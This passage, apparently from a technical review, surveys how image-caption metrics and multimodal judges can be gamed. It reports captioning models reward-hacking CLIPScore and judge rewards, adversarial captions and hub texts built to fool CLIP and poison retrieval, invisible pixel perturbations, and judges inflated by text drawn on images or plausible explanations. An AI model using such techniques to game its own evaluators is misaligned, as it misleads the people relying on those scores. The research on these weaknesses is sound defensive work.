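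A leaderboard could still change if the metric consistently scores one model's habits higher, for example because the other model writes "expensive" more often. The formula doesn't account for this, or for both models describing the same altered photo, which probably moves their scores in the same direction.

The reported numbers have another problem. Two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to come out in either order, so the risk can't exceed 50%. Yet Agarwal and colleagues say it often exceeds 70% for a gap of 0.3%. Until someone explains this, the 37% is best treated as a rough sign that single-image comparisons are unstable.

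### Invariance-calibrated scoring

Agarwal and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining, which they call invariance-calibrated scoring. It has four steps:

1. Make harmless variants of an image-caption pair and group them into families, such as spatial changes and adjectives.
2. For each family, find the median absolute change in the metric's score, Δ.
3. Subtract a weighted sum of these values from the original score S: calibrated score = S − λ × (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …).
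4. Choose λ on separate development data. They try values from 0 to 1 and look for the largest reduction in sensitivity that costs at most 0.01 in correlation with UMIC and FLEUR.

For example, a caption might score 0.70, with changes of 0.05 for one family and 0.03 for another. With weights of one half and a λ of 0.45, about the value chosen for CLIPScore, the calibrated score is 0.70 − 0.45 × 0.04 = 0.682.

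The reported gains are large. CLIPScore's median sensitivity to spatial changes fell from 5.4 to 2.7, and its flip risk for repositioned objects from 36% to 15%.

It isn't clear how the formula produces these gains. Suppose a family contains only the vertical flip, and a photo scores 0.70 upright and 0.75 upside down. Flipping either version gives the other, so Δ is 0.05 for both. The formula subtracts the same amount from both scores, and the gap stays at 0.05. Subtracting a fixed amount estimated on the development data wouldn't close the gap either. With larger families the two versions can get different penalties, but nothing in the formula ensures that these bring the scores closer. The published results may depend on a step the paper doesn't describe.

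Another weakness in the choice of λ is that it uses UMIC and FLEUR in place of human judgments. Flips and repositioning affect both metrics almost as strongly as they affect CLIPScore, and UMIC was wrong on 46% of the pairs in Ahmadi and Agrawal's test. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by checking the calibrated scores against human preferences. With calibration, CLIPScore's accuracy went from 68.0% to 67.2% on Flickr8k-CF and from 64.5% to 65.4% on Composite, both changes within the margin of error. Calibration therefore seems to do little harm on the usual, mostly easy pairs, but it is unknown whether it makes a metric worse at detecting a single wrong detail.

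### Metrics trained on faulty captions

Another approach is to train the metric on captions with deliberate errors. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *PR-MCS*, fine-tuned a multilingual version of CLIP's text encoder on captions they had damaged by repeating, removing, masking or shuffling words, or by swapping the positions of key words. The training pulls the vectors of the image and the original caption together and pushes the damaged caption's vector away from both.

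Damaging the captions lowered the baseline metrics' scores by only about 3% to 7% in most tests. The drop was much larger for PR-MCS, reaching 79% on English COCO captions. PR-MCS had a tau-c of 0.506 on Flickr8k-Expert, close to CLIPScore's 0.515, although the PR-MCS figure is an average over translated captions.

"Perturbation-robust" in the full name of PR-MCS means that the metric detects damaged text, not that its score stays stable under harmless changes, which Kim and colleagues didn't test. The main test used the same five kinds of damage as the training. The training also pushes a caption with a few repeated words towards a similarity of zero, as if it described a different picture, which is much too harsh for a minor fault.

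BEiTScore, the small metric by Gomes and colleagues, is a more recent attempt. Its training data includes fluent captions in which a language model has changed objects, actions, numbers, positions or who does what to whom. Gomes and colleagues tested it on several benchmarks in which the wrong caption differs from the right one in a single respect. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the smaller CLIPScore model, the larger BEiTScore model, FLEUR, and VQAScore, which asks a question-answering model whether the image shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

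| Test | CLIPScore | FLEUR | VQAScore | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 93.6 | 91.0 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.2 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| Who does what reversed | 59.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 93.9 |
| Wrong number | 64.2 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 60.6 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| Winoground, all matches right | 8.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 34.5 |

Guessing scores 50% on the first five tests. Winoground is harder. Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the metric must match them correctly in both directions. Guessing scores 16.7%, and people score 85.5%. BEiTScore beats VQAScore on four of the first five tests but trails it by about 10 points on Winoground, possibly because BEiTScore has partly learned the kinds of error in its training data.

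Gomes and colleagues also trained a version on human ratings alone, without the faulty captions. Both versions had a correlation of 59.5 with human judgments on Composite, and on Polaris the full version had 63.2 against 62.2. But on nocaps-FOIL, which replaces one object in a caption with a related one, the full version's average precision was 87.3 and the other's was 72.5. A researcher who checked only the correlations would have seen almost no reason to train on the faulty captions.

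Metrics that compare images and captions piece by piece can still miss swapped details. *MSD-Score* (Kan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution of vectors for image patches with the distribution for the caption's words, so that averaging doesn't hide a single invented object. The part of the metric that makes this comparison picks the right caption 94% of the time when one object is wrong, but only 64% of the time when two objects or attributes have swapped places.

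Caption metrics also handle misread signs poorly. In an example from *Rigel*, the new metric gave a score of 0.78 to a caption that changed "crepes" on a sign to "cremes" and left out the background.

A metric that detects wrong details well may still give different scores after harmless changes. FLEUR does well on most of the tests in the table, but its scores rose by 6.6% when Agarwal and colleagues flipped the photos. Gomes and colleagues don't report tests with flipped photos, moved objects or added adjectives, so we don't know whether BEiTScore would do better.

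### Scores for long captions

A standard CLIPScore also ignores the end of a long caption, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Gomes and colleagues built a test in which all the errors come after that limit. CLIPScore and PAC-S were right in 0% of cases, because they always gave the correct and incorrect captions the same score. BEiTScore was right in 90.7%. LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer text, was right in 67% to 69%, so a metric can still miss errors when it processes the whole caption.

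A metric's scores can also be misleading even when it ranks descriptions correctly. Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image—Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, asked people how well long descriptions matched their images and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. CLIPScore correlated with the ratings at 0.90 but differed from them by 0.35 on average. A website that rejected descriptions with a CLIPScore below 0.5 would therefore make many mistakes.

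Gambetti and Han's simplest correction passes the cosine similarity s through an S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β)). With invented values of α = 40 and β = −10, a cosine of 0.20 becomes 0.12 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.88. They fitted the two parameters to matching and mismatched pairs, without using the human ratings. With a different encoder that accepts long text, the correction gave a correlation of 0.93 and an average difference of only 0.08.

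The function always rises with s when α is positive, so it can't change which of two captions scores higher, even when the higher-scoring one is wrong. It does make a cut-off such as 0.5 more meaningful. The human test also had only 25 pairs, of which ten were correct, ten had a description of another image, and only five had partly altered text. With so many easy pairs, even a metric that ignores the end of every description can reach a correlation of 0.90.

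## Captions and images optimised to score high

A researcher might train a captioning model to raise its CLIPScore in order to get better captions, but training reinforces any change that raises the score, even if the captions don't improve. An attacker can run a similar search for high-scoring text, for instance to get a false caption accepted or to make one piece of text the top result for thousands of unrelated photos.

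### Captioning models trained on CLIPScore

Captioning models usually train in two stages. They first learn to predict the next word of human captions, and then they write their own captions and learn from a reward. In the standard method for the second stage, self-critical sequence training, the model writes two captions for each photo. It writes one by always picking the most likely next word, and the other by searching over several likely sentences. If the searched caption gets a reward of 0.80 and the other gets 0.75, training makes the searched caption more likely, in proportion to the 0.05 difference.

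The usual reward was CIDEr, which favours typical wording over detail. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried CLIPScore instead. The last column of the table shows how often a CLIP model found the right photo from the caption.

| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
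| CLIPScore reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar reward | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training with CLIPScore as the reward raised scores far above the 0.759 that human captions get on COCO, but the captions became incoherent. One about an airport ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn".

The captions from the model trained on CLIPScore did contain more detail, though. Cho and colleagues collected detailed human descriptions of 1,000 images and checked how many of the words about the background each model's captions included. The model trained on CLIPScore scored 20.8 and the one trained on CIDEr scored 13.1. The retrieval results are weaker evidence of detail because the retrieval model was also a CLIP model.

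To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a small classifier to CLIP's text encoder. It estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical, and it learned from human captions in which a program had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words. The new reward is

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g.

A broken caption with a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a g of 0 gets a reward of 1.72, while a grammatical one with a CLIPScore of 0.79 and a g of 1 gets 2.58. Including g in the reward removed most of the repetition. In comparisons on 50 images, people preferred the new captions 51% of the time and the CIDEr-trained model's captions 31% of the time, and the rest were ties.

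### Two repairs from 2024

Training a captioning model only to raise its CLIPScore can make nearly all of its captions ungrammatical. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, trained a model with a larger image encoder this way. Its CLIPScore reached 0.865, but its CIDEr score was 1.1 and an automatic classifier rated only 2.6% of its captions as grammatical. PAC-S worked better as the reward, raising that share to 72.6%, but one caption still began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors".

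Their alternative, DiCO, has three steps:

1. The captioning model writes five captions for a photo.
2. The metric picks the best one.
3. Training makes that caption more likely relative to the other four, and measures each change in probability against the original model.

The comparison with the original model discourages the new one from drifting too far. A similar penalty helped Laidlaw and colleagues' language model keep its true reward. When trained on CLIPScore, DiCO scored 0.837, which was 0.028 lower than direct training, but it recovered nearly all of the lost grammar, with 95.4% of its captions grammatical. When trained on PAC-S, DiCO scored 0.877, higher than the 0.862 that direct training reached with its repetitive captions.

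People also compared captions from other models with those from DiCO trained on PAC-S, for 1,000 COCO photos. Ties counted as half a win for each side. Captions from Cho and colleagues' model, trained on CLIPScore alone, won 11.2% of comparisons on helpfulness to someone who can't see the photo and 17.9% on correctness. Captions from a model trained directly on PAC-S won 44.6% on helpfulness, so moderate repetition seems to have bothered people less than the grammar figures suggest.

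DiCO restrains the captioning model without changing the metric. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) proposed Self-Cap, which repairs the metric instead. They first trained captioning models on CLIPScore and PAC-S and collected the resulting captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP to score these captions below human ones, and used the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward for another captioning model.

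| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |

The source of the bad captions mattered a lot. When a program made them by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words in human captions, the final CIDEr score was only 41.2, about the same as with plain PAC-S. Adding these artificial errors to the captions from the trained models lowered the score from 81.4 to 60.4. So a metric that handles the errors its designers thought of may still have weaknesses that training exposes. Self-Cap also repairs the metric only once, and a longer search against the new metric could turn up new errors.

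### Newer rewards

Captioning models now write whole paragraphs, and researchers often train them with rewards from multimodal judges, which are models that read an image and its caption and rate the caption. Captioning models can easily exploit these rewards. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model with two different judges. One judge had been trained mostly on short captions, and the model's captions shrank until it wrote only a colon followed by the word "description". The other judge scored long captions higher, and the model learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

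Xing and colleagues proposed a more objective reward for captions. They give the caption to a language model that can't see the image and ask it multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of correct answers. They kept only questions that a model could answer with the image but not without it.

The original model averaged 39.9 on a group of question-answering tests that use the caption in the same way. Training with the first judge lowered the average to 38.4, while training with the second raised it to 42.5 despite the irrelevant passages. Training with the new reward raised it to 48.3, but the comparison favours this reward because the tests measure almost exactly what it trains.

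In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested CapRL more broadly and found that it too had over-optimised its reward. They used three scores: DCScore, which measures how correct and complete a caption is; CaptionQA, which measures how well it helps a model answer questions; and CapArena, which compares captions in pairs.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
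| Original Qwen2.5-VL | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL, equal weights | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Without length limits | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

CapRL's captions became much more useful for answering questions, but they also tripled in length and lost more of the pairwise comparisons. Longer captions help answer more questions, and CapRL's reward has no term for readability.

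BalCapRL combines three rewards. A language model splits each caption into single statements, and the first reward is the share of statements that are true and concern something a person could point to in the image. The second is the share of a reference caption's statements that the new caption covers. The third is a rating of the new caption's language, and it drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

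The lower rows of the table show what the model exploits when one part is missing. Without the language reward, it writes very long captions. Without the pointing rule, it fills its captions with commentary that no one can check, such as praise for the "sense of calm and tranquility" in a photo of three stone blocks. Without length limits, it writes very little, probably because a short caption contains fewer mistakes.

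BalCapRL's CapArena score rose to −3.8 with tuned weights. Small differences on CapArena don't mean much, because the paper reports both −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same model. But the score dropped by 39 points without the language reward and by 74 without the pointing rule, and that 7-point discrepancy is too small to explain either drop.

Combining several rewards makes exploitation harder, but each added reward addresses a weakness that someone had already noticed. *CapRL++* (2026) still describes reward models and judges as exploitable in this way, and adds that the problem is worse for video.

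### False captions that CLIP prefers

The next kind of search looks for errors on purpose. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, built a benchmark called MAC, in which a language model makes small changes to a true caption so that it no longer fits the image but CLIP scores it higher. The attacker needs CLIP's output vectors but not its weights or gradients. A change succeeds only if it meets four conditions:

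- **Image similarity:** The new caption has a higher cosine similarity to the image than the original caption does.
- **Meaning:** Several language models that test whether one sentence follows from another all give the pair a score below 0.5.
- **Distance:** The number of changed tokens is less than half the average caption length. On COCO the limit is about 5.2, so a caption can have at most five changes.
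- **Rules:** The caption follows the instructions in the prompt and avoids banned shortcuts, such as simply adding "not".

In one example, the language model replaced "reaching for the keys" with "accidentally typing an email", and the similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.37. The attack success rate is the share of captions for which all four conditions hold.

The second condition compares only the two texts. A change that adds a true detail would also pass, because the detail doesn't follow from the original caption. This may not happen often. Five people checked 50 captions from the video part of the benchmark, and the automatic test agreed well with them even when they could see the video (F1 score of 0.91). Ahn and colleagues didn't report the same check for COCO photos.

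MAC also measures how varied the changes are, because an attack that always inserts the same word would be easy to block. It records every inserted or deleted word with its part of speech, such as "insert, noun, man", and computes the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of all changes that are of one kind. If every change is the same, H is 0. If the changes are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, H is about 6.9 with natural logarithms. A second measure is the number of different kinds divided by the total number of changes.

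These are the results for CLIP on COCO, with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, writing the changes:

| Method | Attempts per caption | CLIP prefers the new caption | All four conditions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe prompts | 1 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 7.31 |
| Prompt to deceive | 1 | 28.5% | 6.9% | 7.56 |
| Prompt to deceive | 4 | 37.3% | 19.2% | 7.57 |
| With self-training | 4 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 7.45 |
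| With self-training for variety | 4 | 47.9% | 42.1% | 7.75 |

SugarCrepe is an older benchmark whose wrong captions weren't written for a particular encoder. With one attempt using its prompts, 11% of captions scored higher than the original in CLIP, compared with 48% for the full attack. A researcher who tested CLIP only on captions from the single attempt would badly underestimate how often it can go wrong.

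Ahn and colleagues self-train the language model by having it write 64 versions of each training caption and fine-tuning it on the versions that succeed. To increase variety, they choose the successful version that raises the entropy most.

Captions selected to fool CLIP can also fool other models. They met all four conditions for SigLIP 29.4% of the time and for BLIP, an older image-text model, 19.8% of the time, so an attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with swapped words, resisted these captions better than CLIP did, and the attack succeeded 25.4% of the time. But much of this apparent robustness disappeared when Ahn and colleagues selected captions against NegCLIP itself, which raised the success rate to 40.8%, almost as high as for CLIP.

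### One text for every photo

MAC needs a new caption for each image, but Deguchi and colleagues found single texts that CLIP models place close to thousands of unrelated photos. Such a text is called a hub, and the method for finding one has three steps.

Scaling the vector of every photo in a tuning set to length 1 and averaging them gives the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the photos. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, but their average, (0.8, 0.4), has a similarity of 0.89 to both.

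Turning a vector back into text is harder than encoding text as a vector, so Deguchi and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct COCO captions from their vectors. They then used it to generate 4,096 candidate texts from the average vector and kept the one with the highest average score on the tuning photos.

To refine the text, a program picks a position, tries every token in the vocabulary there, and keeps the few versions that score highest. It repeats this until no single replacement raises the score.

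For a small CLIP model, the last step took 382 rounds and about three and a half hours on eight graphics cards. It doesn't use gradients, so it counts as a black-box attack, but it has to encode millions of texts. This is easy with a model anyone can download and much harder with a paid service that limits requests.

Deguchi and colleagues used an optimised but meaningless string of 23 tokens as the caption for every photo in the COCO test set. Its average CLIPScore was 0.842, compared with 0.759 for the human captions. For one photo of two boys with skateboards, the string scored 1.012 and the human caption scored 0.793. A captioning model that ignored its input and always output this string would therefore get a higher average CLIPScore than the human captions.

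They repeated the search for ten encoders, and on COCO the hub text had a higher average score than the human captions every time. One of the ten, a large DFN model from Apple, had correlated well with human ratings in earlier work. Its hub text still scored higher than the human caption on 90% of the photos, so a high correlation with human ratings does not imply robustness.

The hub texts were tuned on COCO photos and work less well on other kinds of photo. On nocaps, a dataset with many objects that COCO lacks, the hub text beat the human average for only five of the ten encoders. For the large DFN model, the hub text's win rate fell from 90% to 41%. An attacker would do best with tuning photos that resemble the target collection.

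### Hub texts in a search collection

Deguchi and colleagues also added the hub texts to the captions that a retrieval model searches. The table shows top-1 precision (the same as Recall@1) before and after they inserted a single hub text.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN, large | 70.4% | 41.1% | 92.2% | 63.4% |
| LAION CLIP, large | 64.7% | 59.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
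| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 57.0% | 52.4% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, small | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

On both datasets, the encoder with the best clean score has the worst attacked score. On COCO, the DFN model scores 20 points higher than the small CLIP model without the attack and 3 points lower with it. Someone who used only clean scores to choose an encoder for a collection that strangers can add to would pick the wrong one.

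Each model had its own hub text, however, so the scores in the attacked column come from five different attacks. A small drop can mean that the model is robust or that the search found a weak hub text. The second explanation is plausible for the LAION model, which has the highest attacked scores. On COCO, an older search method found a text with an average CLIPScore of 0.767 for this model, while the new method's text scored only 0.747.

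Inserting a random caption had no effect on top-1 precision, so the damage comes from the hub text itself. Inserting 1,000 copies of the hub text instead of one hardly changed top-1 precision, but it pushed correct captions out of the first 1,000 results. For the DFN model, recall@1000, here the share of all correct captions found, fell from 99.7% to 24.2%. Removing duplicates would stop the attack that uses many copies but not the single insertion. Hub images can do similar damage when people search with text.

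### Checking for fluency

Readers would probably reject a meaningless string as a caption, and Deguchi and colleagues agree that other models could probably detect their hub texts. But they argue that real search systems don't always have such a filter, that checking every text takes a lot of computation, and that a strict filter would also remove good texts with technical terms or new words. Computation is less of a problem for a caption metric, which has to check only a few thousand short captions, so it makes sense to add a fluency check there.

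The check would still miss a lot, because MAC's captions are mostly ordinary sentences that say something false, and the commentary about the stone blocks is fluent.

An attacker who knows about the filter could also apply it during the search, rejecting any replacement that makes the text too unlikely. Deguchi and colleagues didn't try this, so it isn't clear how well a fluent hub text would score. In caption training, DiCO restored the grammar while lowering CLIPScore by only 0.028, but each of its captions had to fit just one photo, and a fluent sentence that fits thousands is probably harder to find.

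A more direct test for hubs is to also score the caption against a few hundred random photos. An ordinary caption should score low on most of them, while a hub text will score high whether or not it is fluent. This test wouldn't catch MAC's captions, because each is written for one image.

### Images altered to score high

Checks on the text don't help if the attacker changes the image. CLIP's cosine similarity is also a common score for programs that edit or generate images from a written description. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, attacked it with a perturbation budget of 2/255, which is usually too small to see. On a set of image-editing tasks, the attack lowered the scores of good edits by a model called Imagic and raised the scores of the unedited originals and of pure noise.

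| Images | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM, clean | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Not edited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, noise scored about as high as the untouched good edits and far above the attacked ones. The unedited images are the more practical problem, because a program that returned the user's photo with only an invisible perturbation would score 0.355, compared with 0.303 for a real edit.

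CLIP-JEM is Ganz and Elad's more robust version of CLIP. They fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images so that small perturbations would change its scores less. They also generated images by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the score for a given text, then trained the encoder to score these images below real photos.

CLIP-JEM kept the three groups in the right order under attack, but its already small margin between edited and unedited images fell from 0.021 to 0.009. The test used only one very small attack budget, and a somewhat larger one might reverse the order.

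## Multimodal judges and inflated scores

CLIPScore compares one vector for the image with one for the caption, so it often misses a wrong number or two swapped objects. Researchers increasingly use multimodal judges instead, because these process the image and text together and can follow written instructions about what to rate. They also tend to agree with human ratings more often, as FLEUR and GPT-4o did in the earlier comparisons with CLIPScore. But those comparisons used ordinary captions, and judges can give high scores to bad inputs.

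### Three ways to get a score

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) groups judges by how they turn a model's output into a number. Suppose the text is "three flamingos drinking in a meadow".

The first kind, which includes VQAScore, prompts the model with a single question, such as "Does this figure show three flamingos drinking in a meadow?" The score is the probability that the model answers "yes".

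Another kind splits the text into small questions: are there flamingos, are there three, are they drinking, and is this a meadow? If the model answers yes to three of the four, the score is 0.75. Two examples are DSG, which uses only yes-or-no questions, and TIFA, which also uses multiple choice.

The last kind simply prompts the model for a rating, for instance from 0 to 5, sometimes with an explanation. FLEUR is of this kind, although it also smooths the rating.

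### Text and boxes drawn on the image

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether visible edits can raise a judge's rating without making the image match its instruction any better. They built FRAME, a benchmark of 500 generated images with their instructions, 100 each for people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get a wide range of quality, they changed parts of some instructions before generating the images, so a request for three flamingos in a meadow might produce four in a rainforest. People then rated how well each image matched the original instruction on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 2.57.

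Eight models rated the images directly, from 0 to 5, before and after eight kinds of edit. One edit added boxes around objects, and three added text: the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the whole instruction. The other four applied a beauty filter to faces, changed the brightness, changed the midtones, or added a black border.

Writing the whole instruction on the image worked most consistently. These are the average ratings over the five domains:

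| Judge | Original image | Instruction written on it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.71 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | 3.77 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | 4.68 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 2.16 | 0.82 |

Across the 40 combinations of judge and domain, the rise ranged from 3% for GPT-4.1-mini on illustrations to 110% for LLaVA-1.5 on animals. The 110% rise is so large partly because the average started at only 0.83.

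The instruction raised the average rating in all 40 combinations, but Hwang and colleagues tried five positions for the text and reported the most effective one each time. Even an edit with no real effect would often raise the rating in at least one position. But when they ran the same search with the words "Reference Image", the average rose in only 21 combinations, so the content of the text does seem to matter.

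The evidence for brightness is weaker. Most of the gains were a few per cent, even with the best of 16 settings. The prompt also asked about image quality, which a brighter picture may really improve. The effect of boxes depended heavily on the judge. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's average scores in all four domains where Hwang and colleagues tried them.

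Small rises in score can still change a ranking. When GPT-4.1-mini compared two sets of images generated from the same instructions, the first set won no more often than the second in four of the five domains. After Hwang and colleagues wrote the instructions onto the images in the first set, it won more often than the second in all four.

Changing the prompt helped very little. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the effect of the written text from 5.8% to 5.3%, and with step-by-step reasoning the effect was 6.0%. Reasoning also made the boxes more effective, changing their effect from −1.0% to +4.1%. This test used the judge that the written text affected least, so it isn't clear how much prompting would help the LLaVA models.

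### A preference for informative answers

Judges can also give inflated scores when nobody has edited the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that choose the better of two text answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question was about a park's name, which the image didn't show. The judge chose an answer containing an invented name that was supposedly on a bench, even though the same model said no name was visible when asked directly.

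They call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it adds explanations, facts or context beyond a minimal reply, whether or not these are true. To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without the image. They then calculated

bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative.

The "better" answer is the one people chose. GPT-4o and human annotators picked the same answer as more informative in 91% of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94% of 100 pairs from another.

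The table gives percentages for one of the benchmarks, whose tasks include captioning. The last column shows the bias after a correction called BIRCH.

| Judge | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Better answer more informative | Better answer less informative | Bias | Bias with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 35.9 |
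| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | – | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Removing the image hardly lowered accuracy. Pairs with a less informative correct answer may be harder, which could explain some of the bias, but difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, and GPT-4o's was 26.3%. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's bias fell only from 59.0 to 44.6, so a preference for length can't explain all of it either.

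The better answer was also the more informative one in 68% of the pairs, so always picking the more informative answer would be slightly more accurate than any of the eight judges tested. If the better answer were the more informative one in only half the pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be (85.3 + 26.3)/2, or about 56%. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often by favoring informative answers, and that agreement may disappear once someone writes detailed but false answers to exploit this.

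BIRCH makes the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a single reference, and compare the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, but its accuracy was still only 45.3% when the better answer was the less informative one. In a timing test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, BIRCH took about twice as long as ordinary judging.

### More recent judges

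Some newer judges depend much more on the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models that rated text responses from 1 to 10. It replaced the image with a black or unrelated one and measured the drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop. For example, a fall from 9 to 5 is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.50. A good judge should come close to 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
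|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |

These differences don't simply follow general ability, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models. Lee and colleagues also wrote the question or its keywords on the image, and most scores stayed fairly stable. But their measure doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so it can't show whether the text inflated the scores as it did on FRAME.

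Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that a short supporting explanation can also make judges less likely to reject a wrong answer. They gave 14 judges 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about images, with and without such explanations. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and 29.7% with them. Generic explanations that didn't support the answer made the judges reject slightly more wrong answers.

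The explanations mainly made judges more willing to accept any answer, a change that overall accuracy barely reflected. The average judge caught about 12 fewer wrong answers but accepted about 9 more correct ones, so its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Among the newer judges, GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, although explanations misled Luna on a second dataset. A newer judge may therefore be more robust, but only testing that model can show whether it is.

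### Changes too small to see

The edits in FRAME are easy for a person to spot. Wang and colleagues built RobustMLLMJudge, a framework that also tests perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel. The attacker submits an image and tries to get the highest possible score. They know the judge's prompt and the text or safety policy, but can change only the image. The framework includes white-box and black-box attacks, as well as a grey-box setting in which the attacker has a related public model but not the judge itself.

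Wang and colleagues compared nine existing kinds of attack: blur, noise, borders, boxes, overlaid text and four methods that optimise the pixels. They also added their own, MGSIA, which changes the image so that the model tends to answer "yes" to simple questions about the desired content, and so that the model's internal representation of the image resembles those of images it rates highly. MGSIA is meant to exploit what different judges have in common rather than the wording of one prompt.

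The main test measured how well each of 750 images from the image generator DALL-E 3 matched its text. The table shows white-box results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kind of judge | Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clean | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | VQAScore | 63.0 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| Small questions | DSG | 87.4 | 98.1 | 82.4 | 96.6 |
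| Small questions | TIFA | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 96.6 |
| Direct rating | VIEScore | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| Direct rating | T2I-CompBench++ | 84.3 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 94.6 |
| Direct rating | Hwang and colleagues' prompt | 84.8 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 94.0 |

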